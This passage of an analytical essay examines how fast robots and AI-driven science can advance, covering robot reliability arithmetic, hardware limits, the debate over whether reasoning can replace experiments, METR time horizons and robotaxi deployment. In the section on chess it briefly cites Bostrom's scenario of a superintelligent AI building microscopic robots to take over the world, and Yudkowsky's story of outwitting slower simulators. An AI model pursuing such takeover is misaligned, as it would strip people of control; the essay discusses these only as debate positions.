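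When Understanding AI checked in September, more than seven months later, no company had announced a solution to any of them. Companies may have had other priorities, since a robot that can throw a yo-yo is hard to sell. But several of the tasks are ordinary chores, and Physical Intelligence's robot had already done something close to one of them when it made beds in homes that were new to it, though it often needed more than one try.

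### Reliability over many steps

Nearly all these tasks take a person a few minutes at most. Longer jobs are harder because the chances of failure accumulate, as in the estimate for Skild AI's S1. At 99% per step, a job with 100 independent steps succeeds

0.99^100 = 0.37,

or 37% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, the robot needs 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9% per step, so it has to fail ten times less often.

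Warehouse picking mostly avoids this problem because each item is a separate short job, and dropping one doesn't affect the next. A robot that assembles a cabinet has to get every step right, since one misplaced panel can ruin the result. This helps explain why a 99% success rate is high enough to sell robots for warehouse picking but too low for furniture assembly.

The calculation assumes that every mistake is final, but a robot that notices a mistake can often try again. Let q be the chance that an attempt at a step fails, and c the share of failures that the robot notices and can undo. The chance that the step fails for good is then

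f = q(1 − c) / (1 − qc).

The numerator is the chance of a failure that the robot can't correct, and the denominator accounts for repeated attempts. If q is 1% and the robot can correct 90% of its failures, f falls to about 0.1%, which is about what it would be if the robot failed a tenth as often and corrected nothing. The job with 100 steps then succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%.

Even a clumsy robot can finish a long job if it is good at correcting its mistakes. A robot that fails one attempt in ten would almost never get through 100 steps without correcting any. If it can correct 99% of those failures, it finishes the job 89% of the time and needs only about 11% more attempts.

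Robots can already correct some of their own mistakes. Rivière and Denain describe a Skild AI robot that straightened earphones it had put into their case at the wrong angle, and Figure's package sorter sometimes struggled but recovered. Robots can also call a person for help. If a robot picks 300 items an hour and needs help with 1% of them, it makes three calls an hour, so one employee could look after many robots.

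Some mistakes can't be undone, however. A robot can refold a shirt but can't put a broken egg back together, and food keeps cooking while the robot tries again. The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A robot that doesn't understand an unfamiliar latch will probably fail every time, so retrying is a poor substitute for the ability to transfer skills to new objects.

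Progress in digital AI might improve robots' ability to notice mistakes. Anthropic had language models supervise separate models that controlled robot arms. Newer language models were better at recognizing when a proposed movement would fail. Supervision still lowered performance overall, but the best supervisors lowered it only slightly, and the strongest ones helped on tasks that the arm's own model couldn't do alone.

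Newman's list of skills that robots lack also includes planning the steps of a repair, changing the plan when a bolt sticks, and knowing where a household keeps its supplies or how much help a nursing-home resident needs. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning, while robotics companies work on tasks of five to ten minutes. This work may be hard to divide, because people often change their plans in response to what they discover with their hands. Robots also need better memory. A method that Physical Intelligence announced in March lets its models handle tasks longer than ten minutes, but rebuilding an engine takes hours.

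### Touch, heat and falls

Other items in the catalogue need better hardware. According to Newman, a human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. No robot hand combines all the qualities of a human one. Some match its flexibility, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip, but the sensors don't survive heavy use.

Roboticists disagree about how much touch matters. *Physical AI's next hurdle is not walking, but grasping* (Liao, 2026) cites an MIT professor who considers touch, force and real-world control the central challenge, more than bigger models. Physical Intelligence's results suggest that cameras can partly substitute for touch. Its robots have no force sensors, but a camera close to the fingers shows the rubber bending and the bread flattening under a knife, and the model learns to estimate force from those images. A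 camera helps less when the hand blocks the view, as when a person feels for keys in a pocket.

1X, which makes the home robot NEO, is trying to improve NEO's hands. The new design has touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

Heat limits how long some humanoids can work. A year or two ago the G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60 minutes. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July that newer versions can work for 5 to 15 minutes for every 10 minutes of rest, or about 33% to 60% of the time. Unitree keeps its prices low by using cheaper parts, and more expensive robots may do better.

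Legs add the danger of falling. Most humanoids have to balance all the time, and they collapse if the motors stop. Some of Agility Robotics' robots worked normally for thousands of steps, then fell when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had bent slightly with use until crouching disconnected a cable. Agility keeps its robots in enclosures away from workers, but it plans to let them work near people by having them slow down or stop when someone approaches.

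Putting a robot on wheels prevents most falls and lets it carry heavier batteries. Wheeled robots typically run for 10 to 20 hours, but they can't step over clutter and most can't climb stairs. Software can sometimes compensate for broken hardware, as with a Skild AI model that keeps a robot moving after a motor jams or a limb breaks. But software can't cool an overheated motor, and engineers need time in the field to find faults like the one in Agility's circuit board.

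### Robots at work by December 2026

Agility's humanoid, Digit, has the longest working record. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), the company reports more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, about as much as 32 full-time employees work in a year. At one warehouse near Atlanta, Digit has moved over 100,000 plastic boxes with about 98% accuracy. This is paid work, but almost all of it is one task.

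Announcements are a poor guide to what companies keep using. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms, as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies. Four months later, Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, although it kept the underlying technology. In December 2026, the trade site HumanoidMegaHub reported that Amazon was running a new 62-billion-parameter robot model on 500 robots. Amazon has more than a million robots, most with little autonomy, so the new model controls about one in 2,000.

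Sales figures don't measure useful work either. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped about 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. Most went to factories, research laboratories and schools. The research firm Counterpoint, which has a similar count, attributes most of the growth to theme parks, shops and public venues, where robots may serve mainly to attract visitors.

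Very few homes had received a humanoid robot. At the end of November, 1X was taking orders for NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, but nobody had confirmed a delivery to a customer. Figure sold only to businesses, and Tesla aimed to deliver Optimus to outside customers around the end of 2027.

The clearest exception is in San Francisco, where a startup called Tau Robotics offers home cleaning by humanoids at $30 an hour. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) covered the launch in July, and in December the service was still open only to selected applicants. Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that the company usually sends two robots, but a person operates each one from a central location, with some help from AI. The robots' bodies are evidently good enough for some housework,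 but the robots can't do it without an operator. If the $30 covers both robots, the company earns at most $15 for each hour of an operator's time, before it pays for the robots or the minivan that brings them.

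## Whether reasoning can replace physical experiments

One form of the materialist objection holds that new technology requires experiments, and that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. An AI can design a drug in an afternoon, but someone still has to test it in patients to find out what it does. Even perfect robots wouldn't remove this delay, because cells in a laboratory dish divide at the same rate whether a robot or a technician runs the experiment.

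### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, responded to a scenario in which a superhuman AI learns to design artificial proteins within hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later has the parts of a microscopic machine that can build more advanced machines. Kelly thought the scenario was based on confusing intelligence with work. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that people can solve any problem by thinking hard enough about it.

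His main example is ageing. Nobody could learn how cells age by reading and thinking about every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Collecting that data requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. His other example is particle physics, where even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

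An AI might try to avoid the wait by simulating the cell. Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out, and that scientists have to check it against the real thing, which runs at its own pace. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

Leaving things out of a model is often harmless, however. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without modelling the mountains on the Moon, and AI weather models forecast well partly because they ignore small-scale motion. But astronomers relied on centuries of observations, and the weather models on decades of records. The journalist Timothy B. Lee similarly argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that building an accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world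 data. So a simulator can replace some experiments once people understand a system well, but it helps much less with systems they don't yet understand, such as an ageing cell.

Kelly's argument supports the lag version of the objection, not the impossibility version. He expected AI to accelerate discovery significantly and denied only that the results would be instant. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a critical reply to his 2017 essay, argues that AI could far surpass human thinking but grants that explosive growth is not a safe assumption because the physical world is slow. It adds that people would gladly give a useful AI whatever data and equipment it needed.

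### Why chess is a misleading example

Lee made a related argument in November 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He thinks the success of chess programs has misled people. A chess program has the exact rules, so it can work out what a move will lead to without playing it, whereas an inventor usually has to try something to see what happens. Thomas Edison, for example, tested 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament.

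Lee objected to a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a superintelligent AI designs microscopic robots and uses them to take over the world. Lee expected such an invention to require years of trial and error, very expensive machinery and a lot of human help. When Lee raised this with him, Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose a structure that works even if some measurements are slightly wrong. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them.

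Engineers already do something similar when they make a bridge much stronger than their calculations require. This is a good reply to Lee, because the designer can skip many tests without predicting everything perfectly. But the designer has to know roughly how wrong the calculations could be. Engineers know this for steel bridges because they have built and tested so many, whereas nobody has comparable experience with Bostrom's robots.

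One of Lee's readers objected that the real world also has rules, the laws of physics, and that chess programs also rely on rules of thumb learned from experience. But chess programs can easily get that experience by playing against themselves, whereas an AI learning rules of thumb for nanotechnology would have to practice in a laboratory or a very accurate simulator.

Lee also suspected that AI would level off near human ability on many tasks once it had absorbed what people know. He compared it to a physics student who has read 20 textbooks and would learn little from another 180. AI has since proved results that no textbook contained, which counts against his suspicion in mathematics. But proofs require no physical experiments, so these results don't affect Lee's argument about trial and error.

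### Learning more from each observation

The best-known argument on the other side is a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of superhuman AI. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in reality. One day the stars start to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit (binary digit) per second. After a month and a half, the roughly four million bits form a picture, and the flickering stops for ten years. People study each picture until the next one arrives, and eventually they work out the physics of another universe. Its inhabitants turn out to be slow-witted aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. Humanity outwits them within three of their days, or half a billion years for humans.

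In the story, the humans stand for a fast AI and the aliens for us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from an observation. One extra bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so *n* yes-or-no answers can at best pick out one possibility from 2^n. He argues that this limit is far beyond anything people achieve.

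Edison's search shows how few tests could be enough in theory, and why that minimum is hard to reach. Suppose exactly one of his 1,600 materials would work, and each was equally likely to be the one. Because 2^11 is 2,048, eleven yes-or-no answers could identify it, but only if each answer ruled out about half of the remaining materials. A failed filament test rules out only one material, so Edison would need about 800 tests on average. A better theorist could shorten the list by reasoning that a filament mustn't melt, provided somebody had already measured the melting points. Intelligence therefore saves many experiments when a more informative experiment exists, or when earlier measurements can replace new ones.

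Prior knowledge also explains how people can sometimes infer a lot from very little data. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, describes a study in which half of the respondents recognized Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They could do so because they already knew what he looked like.

In 2023, the computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed answer to the claim about the apple. Titotal argued that an AI would learn a lot from the first few frames, perhaps including that the world has three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. Each later frame would add less, and the twenty-first would add almost nothing to the first twenty.

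More frames wouldn't help, because a webcam can't record the relevant evidence. According to Newton's theory, two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. So a video of two falling apples shows them moving towards the ground but not towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that all masses attract. Henry Cavendish measured this attraction between heavy balls in the 1790s, but he had to build a special balance and shield it from draughts.

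titotal also points out that many other theories fit the video. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything for some unrelated reason. To illustrate the problem, titotal had shown readers one picture of an apple and one of grass and invited them to derive general relativity. Both pictures turned out to be computer graphics, made by programs that contain no theory of gravity at all.

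This answer is strongest against the claim that an AI would *know* the right theory. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would think of it, which is easier to defend, since mathematicians had invented the geometry before Einstein needed it. But an engineer can't do much with a theory that is one of thousands still under consideration. Even in Yudkowsky's story, brilliant people still had two rival theories after ten years of analysis, and the first 128 bits of the second picture showed which was better. Their analysis helped them learn quickly from the new evidence, but they still had to wait for it.

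*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes a small experiment in which models had to discover an artificial law relating three variables. The law had a narrow feature. If the early measurements fell on either side of it, the smooth curves that fit best all agreed across the gap, and the usual preference for simple theories discouraged the model from measuring there. When Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 took at least three measurements across the critical region, it found the correct law in ten trials out of ten. The model could reason well enough once it had the right data, so choosing better measurements would have helped it most.

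Both sides can accept that result. titotal agrees that an AI could have deduced the laws of physics from the same experiments far faster than people did, and that a real AI would have much more data than two pictures. Yudkowsky agrees that information has limits. They disagree about how many new experiments a very intelligent AI would need.

### How much faster a project can go

A simple formula shows why this number matters so much. Suppose a share *p* of a project's time goes to physical waiting, such as growing cells or shipping parts, and the rest goes to thinking. If AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

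1 / ((1 − p)/s + p).

If waiting takes 30% of a project's time and AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.007 + 0.3), or 3.3. The first term in the denominator is the remaining thinking time, and the second is the waiting, which hasn't changed. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Infinitely fast thinking would barely increase the speedup, because waiting already takes up 98% of the remaining time.

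The result changes a great deal if AI also reduces the waiting. If better choices of experiment make the physical part *k* times shorter, the last term becomes p/k. With k = 5 the same project speeds up about 15 times. The table gives the overall speed-up for three kinds of project, again with thinking 100 times faster:

| Share of time spent waiting | Waiting unchanged | Waiting cut fivefold | Waiting cut twentyfold |
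|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 34 | 71 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 15 | 45 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 6.2 | 24 |

Kelly's examples belong in the bottom row, where even an extremely fast thinker achieves little without spending less time on experiments. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. If needing fewer experiments made the waiting 100 times shorter, every project in the table would go 100 times faster.

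The formula can also test a forecast. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. Even if the rest of the work took almost no time, AI would have to cut the wait to about a third if biologists spend 30% of a project waiting, and to about an eighth if they spend 80%. So Amodei could be right even if AI doesn't replace experiments altogether, but faster thinking alone wouldn't be enough in either case.

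*Think Twice* lists three ways to shorten the wait besides choosing better experiments: running each experiment faster, running it with less material, and running many at once. It describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds simultaneously, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Running experiments in parallel saves time only if they don't depend on one another. A chemist can screen a thousand compounds in one day, but if each batch depends on the results of the one before, ten rounds still take ten days. Testing fewer compounds would save money, but it would save time only if it also reduced the number of rounds. Some experiments are also slow because they measure effects over time. A trial of whether a drug still works after five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

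### TasteVal and the number of experiments

The best measurement so far of how much experimental time AI can save comes from research on AI itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In every case, the same separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours.

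For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt and measured how much chip time a model needed to match it. A model that reached the expert's final score after 20 hours instead of 40 would count as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each run did one experiment at a time, so the model saved time as well as money, and *k* in the formula stands for the saving in time. If the same saving applied to the project with 30% waiting, the overall speed-up would rise from 3.3 to about 7. The confidence interval alone gives a range from 3.7 to 13.

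Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether reasoning can replace experiments. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while it waited for results instead of sitting idle. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no improvement. In another test, they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing them, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The best models had closed about half of the gap between the error from a crude guess that repeated the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

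These results support Yudkowsky's side, but chemists and biologists work under harder conditions. Every TasteVal task gave quick, reliable feedback, usually within ten minutes of finishing an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four tasks were too few to rule out chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at deciding whether a result was real. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. That habit would be a bigger problem in a biology laboratory, where results vary more.

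None of the 540 final submissions from models that the researchers examined contained a truly new component. Most combined or adjusted published methods. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either, so this doesn't show that the models were less inventive than people. But it does mean that TasteVal measured efficient searching among known ideas, and provides little evidence about inventions that need a new idea.

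The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Two more doublings would take it above 9. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of chip time, doubled only every 14.6 months, and this rate did not speed up. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

### Backlogs and laboratories

Working scientists report something closer to what Kelly predicted. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. On average they thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing (Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu). The bottleneck had moved from having ideas to testing them. AI was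 helping less in the laboratory, according to Hall's report on the survey in Scientific American, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

Discovery can speed up even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will do better picking them from a thousand good candidates than from twenty, though how much better depends on how well it picks. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI Co-Scientist, told R&D World that choosing experiments is starting to limit research more than carrying them out. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests giving priority to work that settles a whole branch of later questions, even if its immediate result has little value.

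*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98% of the academic scientists who answered its survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, which may be too optimistic. The respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most. Over half of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT concerned reading and writing, which are digital tasks.

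Materials science shows the risk of counting discoveries before anyone has tested them. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its AI had found 2.2 million crystal structures. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports that materials scientists who analysed the structures found "mostly junk" and concluded that the work reported no new materials. Also in 2023, the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. A group led by the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The A-Lab's software had misread X-ray measurements, and many of the products were probably already known.

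The A-Lab is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears. Its robots mixed and heated powders around the clock, so the physical work went quickly. The mistakes were in interpreting the results, a digital task that better AI could do more accurately. But experienced chemists took months to find those mistakes, and a faster laboratory with the same software would only have produced more of them.

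AI systems have since contributed to biology. In 2026 Nature published papers on Co-Scientist and on Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that both systems did in hours the reading, hypothesizing and data analysis that would take a team weeks or months. That is a very large value of *s*, but it is not evidence about *k*, because a possible treatment still has to go through trials in patients.

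AI advice also seems to help less with laboratory work than with written questions about it. In a randomized trial, language models from mid-2025 improved novices' practical work modestly at most, much less than expected from the models' scores on biology tests. Novices may have trouble using good advice, so the trial doesn't show how much the same models would help an experienced scientist.

The need for physical tests will probably slow some sciences much more than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that the formal and theoretical fields will speed up first, because a computer can check their results. Other fields will follow as people find cheaper ways to test ideas, for instance by paying specialist laboratories to run experiments for AI systems. In medicine, AI can search health records for suitable patients, which could shorten the months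 a clinical trial spends on recruitment, but the patients would still have to take the drug for as long as before.

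## Timelines: how fast physical skills improve and reach use

Moravec's paradox suggests an order in which AI will master tasks but doesn't indicate when. To estimate dates for physical work, forecasters need to know how fast AI is improving at it and how long working machines take to come into general use. Researchers have good measurements of AI's progress on software tasks, rough ones for driving, and almost none for manual skills.

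### How METR measures a time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks it for software. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of its hundred-odd tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

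P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, P is 50%. In METR's tests β averages about 0.6, so an AI with a two-hour horizon would have about a 65% chance on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any two-hour piece of office work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, and the professionals who do them know as little about the project as a new employee would.

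METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon on these tasks has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The estimate from an older set of tasks was 165 days. The latest readings are rough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released three months later, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

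### Software compared with driving

In July 2025, METR examined whether AI was improving as quickly at other skills. For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, researchers took published scores from nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long the tasks in each would take a person. They used a different method for Tesla's driving software. The results fell into three groups:

| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Rate of improvement |
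|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | measured differently | doubling about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year |

The figures for computer use show that AI can be far behind at a skill and still improve at it as fast as it does at software. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5 to 7 doublings behind, or about two years at three doublings a year. If both skills keep improving at that rate, computer use will stay about two years behind. Driving improved more slowly, so on these trends it falls further behind software every year.

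Tesla's drivers don't do timed tasks, so METR used the average distance between *disengagements*, when a person has to take over from the software. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures come at a constant rate, and the average time between them is m minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/m). That chance is 50% when t = m ln 2, so a car that needs a person to take over every 100 minutes on average has a time horizon of 69 minutes.

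A forecast depends heavily on which of these rates it uses. Suppose robots succeed half the time at a trade's 5-minute tasks, and a forecaster wants to know when they will do equally well at its 8-hour tasks. Eight hours is 96 times as long as five minutes, so the length of task they can do must double about 6.6 times (log₂ 96). That takes 2.2 years at three doublings a year and 11 years at 0.6. Starting from December 2026, robots would reach 8-hour tasks in early 2029 at the faster rate or late 2037 at the slower one.

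Few customers would pay for a robot that fails half the time. If failures come at a constant rate, a robot with an eight-hour horizon can run for only seven minutes before its chance of failing exceeds 1%. For a 99% chance of lasting the full eight hours, its average time between failures must grow 69-fold, or another 6.1 doublings. That adds two years on the fast trend and ten on the slow one.

### Why the result is fragile

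The slow trend comes only from Tesla's driver-assistance system. METR took the data from a website that collects surveys and readings from two apps, and some owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but couldn't find the data to measure it.

The horizon also depends on what counts as a failure. Between July and September 2026, Waymo's cars in California needed help from its remote staff 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). They had 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. At METR's assumed city speed, Waymo's time horizon is about 4.7 hours if each call for help counts as a failure and about 3,850 hours if only collisions do. At 0.6 doublings a year, going from the lower figure to the higher one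 would take 16 years.

Other physical skills have improved much faster than Tesla's driving. Generalist compared its models on three jobs, and the failure rate fell from 36% for its November 2025 model to 1% for its April 2026 model. The average number of attempts per failure grew 36-fold, or about five doublings in five months. The robots had practiced each job, so this figure doesn't apply to unfamiliar work. It would be a mistake to treat either this rate or Tesla's as the trend for all physical skills.

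Duration is a poor measure of dexterity too. Threading a needle takes seconds and carrying bricks can take all afternoon, but threading the needle is harder for a robot. DYNA's robot folded napkins for 24 hours, but by METR's definition it did hundreds of short tasks, because a long task must be one piece of work that can't easily be split up. METR found that the length of a video barely affects how hard it is for AI to answer questions about it, and left such benchmarks out of its main comparison. It left for future work a test of whether length affects difficulty in RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

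METR warned that each benchmark's result was noisy and that benchmarks are usually easier than real work, because researchers choose tasks that are cheap to run and score. It had data on too few skills with short time horizons to tell whether AI's weakest skills tend to catch up or stagnate.

Trends can also change speed. The software horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, but more quickly towards the end of that period. Forecasters have been slow to adjust. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the length of software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. Physical skills could speed up in the same way, as object recognition did around 2012, but forecasters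 can't predict when from the earlier trend.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Companies have spent more time and money on automating driving than on any other physical skill, and their early forecasts were badly wrong. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. That December, Musk predicted that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 Ford announced plans for a robotaxi without a steering wheel in 2021, and Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years.

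The technology already worked under some conditions. In October 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of the Google project's self-driving cars. But the project, by then called Waymo, didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber later sold its self-driving unit. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, a year after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

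Waymo has since expanded quickly. By September 2026 it ran a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). Fred Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) that in late October it was adding that area within a week. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver since 2020, almost a fifth of them between April and June 2026.

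Tesla is growing fast from a much smaller base than Waymo's. It began offering rides in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the car, and its Austin fleet did not appear to be running fully autonomously until August 2026 (Bonk 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By early September, Tesla had announced a total of one million unsupervised miles, a sharp rise in six weeks (Dow 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Its best week by late October was 558,000 miles. Waymo had averaged seven times as many in the spring, at 3.9 million a week (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

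Several figures that companies announce are hard to compare. In November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas, against Waymo's 1,321, but IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles in December without saying whether they included supervised driving.

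The record of self-driving cars supports the objection that physical automation takes longer than forecast, but counts against the objection that it is impossible. Cars now drive themselves through ordinary traffic, though Musk predicted this would take two years and it took more than ten. Cotra and Lee discuss why the delay was hard to foresee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Timothy B. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years earlier, but nobody could work out how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

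It is less clear how much of this carries over to other robots. A driving mistake can kill someone, so Waymo needed extreme reliability before it could start. Robots whose mistakes do little harm, such as dropping a napkin, can start work much sooner. But driving involves no manipulation, which is the harder skill for robots. The promises also came from people raising money or selling cars, so the failure of those promises is partly evidence about how companies make them.

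### Delay in capability and delay in deployment

A forecast can be wrong because a machine takes longer than expected to work, or because it takes longer to spread once it works. Before 2020, much of the delay in robotaxis came from cars that couldn't yet drive well enough. Since then, more of it has come from deployment, as Waymo builds its fleet and applies for permission to operate in new places.

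At its spring average, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion, so Waymo accounts for roughly 0.006%. Leaving aside any further improvement in driving skill, Waymo would have to grow about 1,600-fold, or 10.7 doublings, to reach a tenth of all US driving. That would take nearly 11 years if it doubled every year, and 18 years at 50% a year, the rate at which its California rides grew between September 2025 and September 2026.

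The two kinds of delay are hard to separate fully. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides fell during the summer. The cars still request help about four times per 100 rides, so a bigger fleet needs more remote staff. Hubbard also reports that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger between July and September, which may mean the fleet grew faster than demand.

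Lee gives a cleaner example of slow deployment. Six years before his conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects this is because they needed too much repair and human labour for a business with thin margins, not because the company lacked a major breakthrough.

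Cotra replied that once production of a useful robot starts doubling every year, forecasters should extrapolate that growth, as they do for solar panels and batteries. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers were shipping humanoids at an annual rate of about 66,000. If output doubled every year from there, they would build their hundred-millionth robot in the eleventh year. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and that scale, so their estimates overlap on production alone. They disagree about when that period begins. Cotra thinks today's robots mainly need better brains. Lee thinks they also need better hands, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week won't sell, no matter how many the factory can make.

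Brooks has a rule of thumb that covers both delays. After a laboratory demonstration, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement to become cheap and work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine of reliability (99.99%, then 99.999%). By this rule, dependable household versions of the robots that made peanut butter sandwiches and turned socks inside out in December 2025 would arrive in late 2035 at the earliest.

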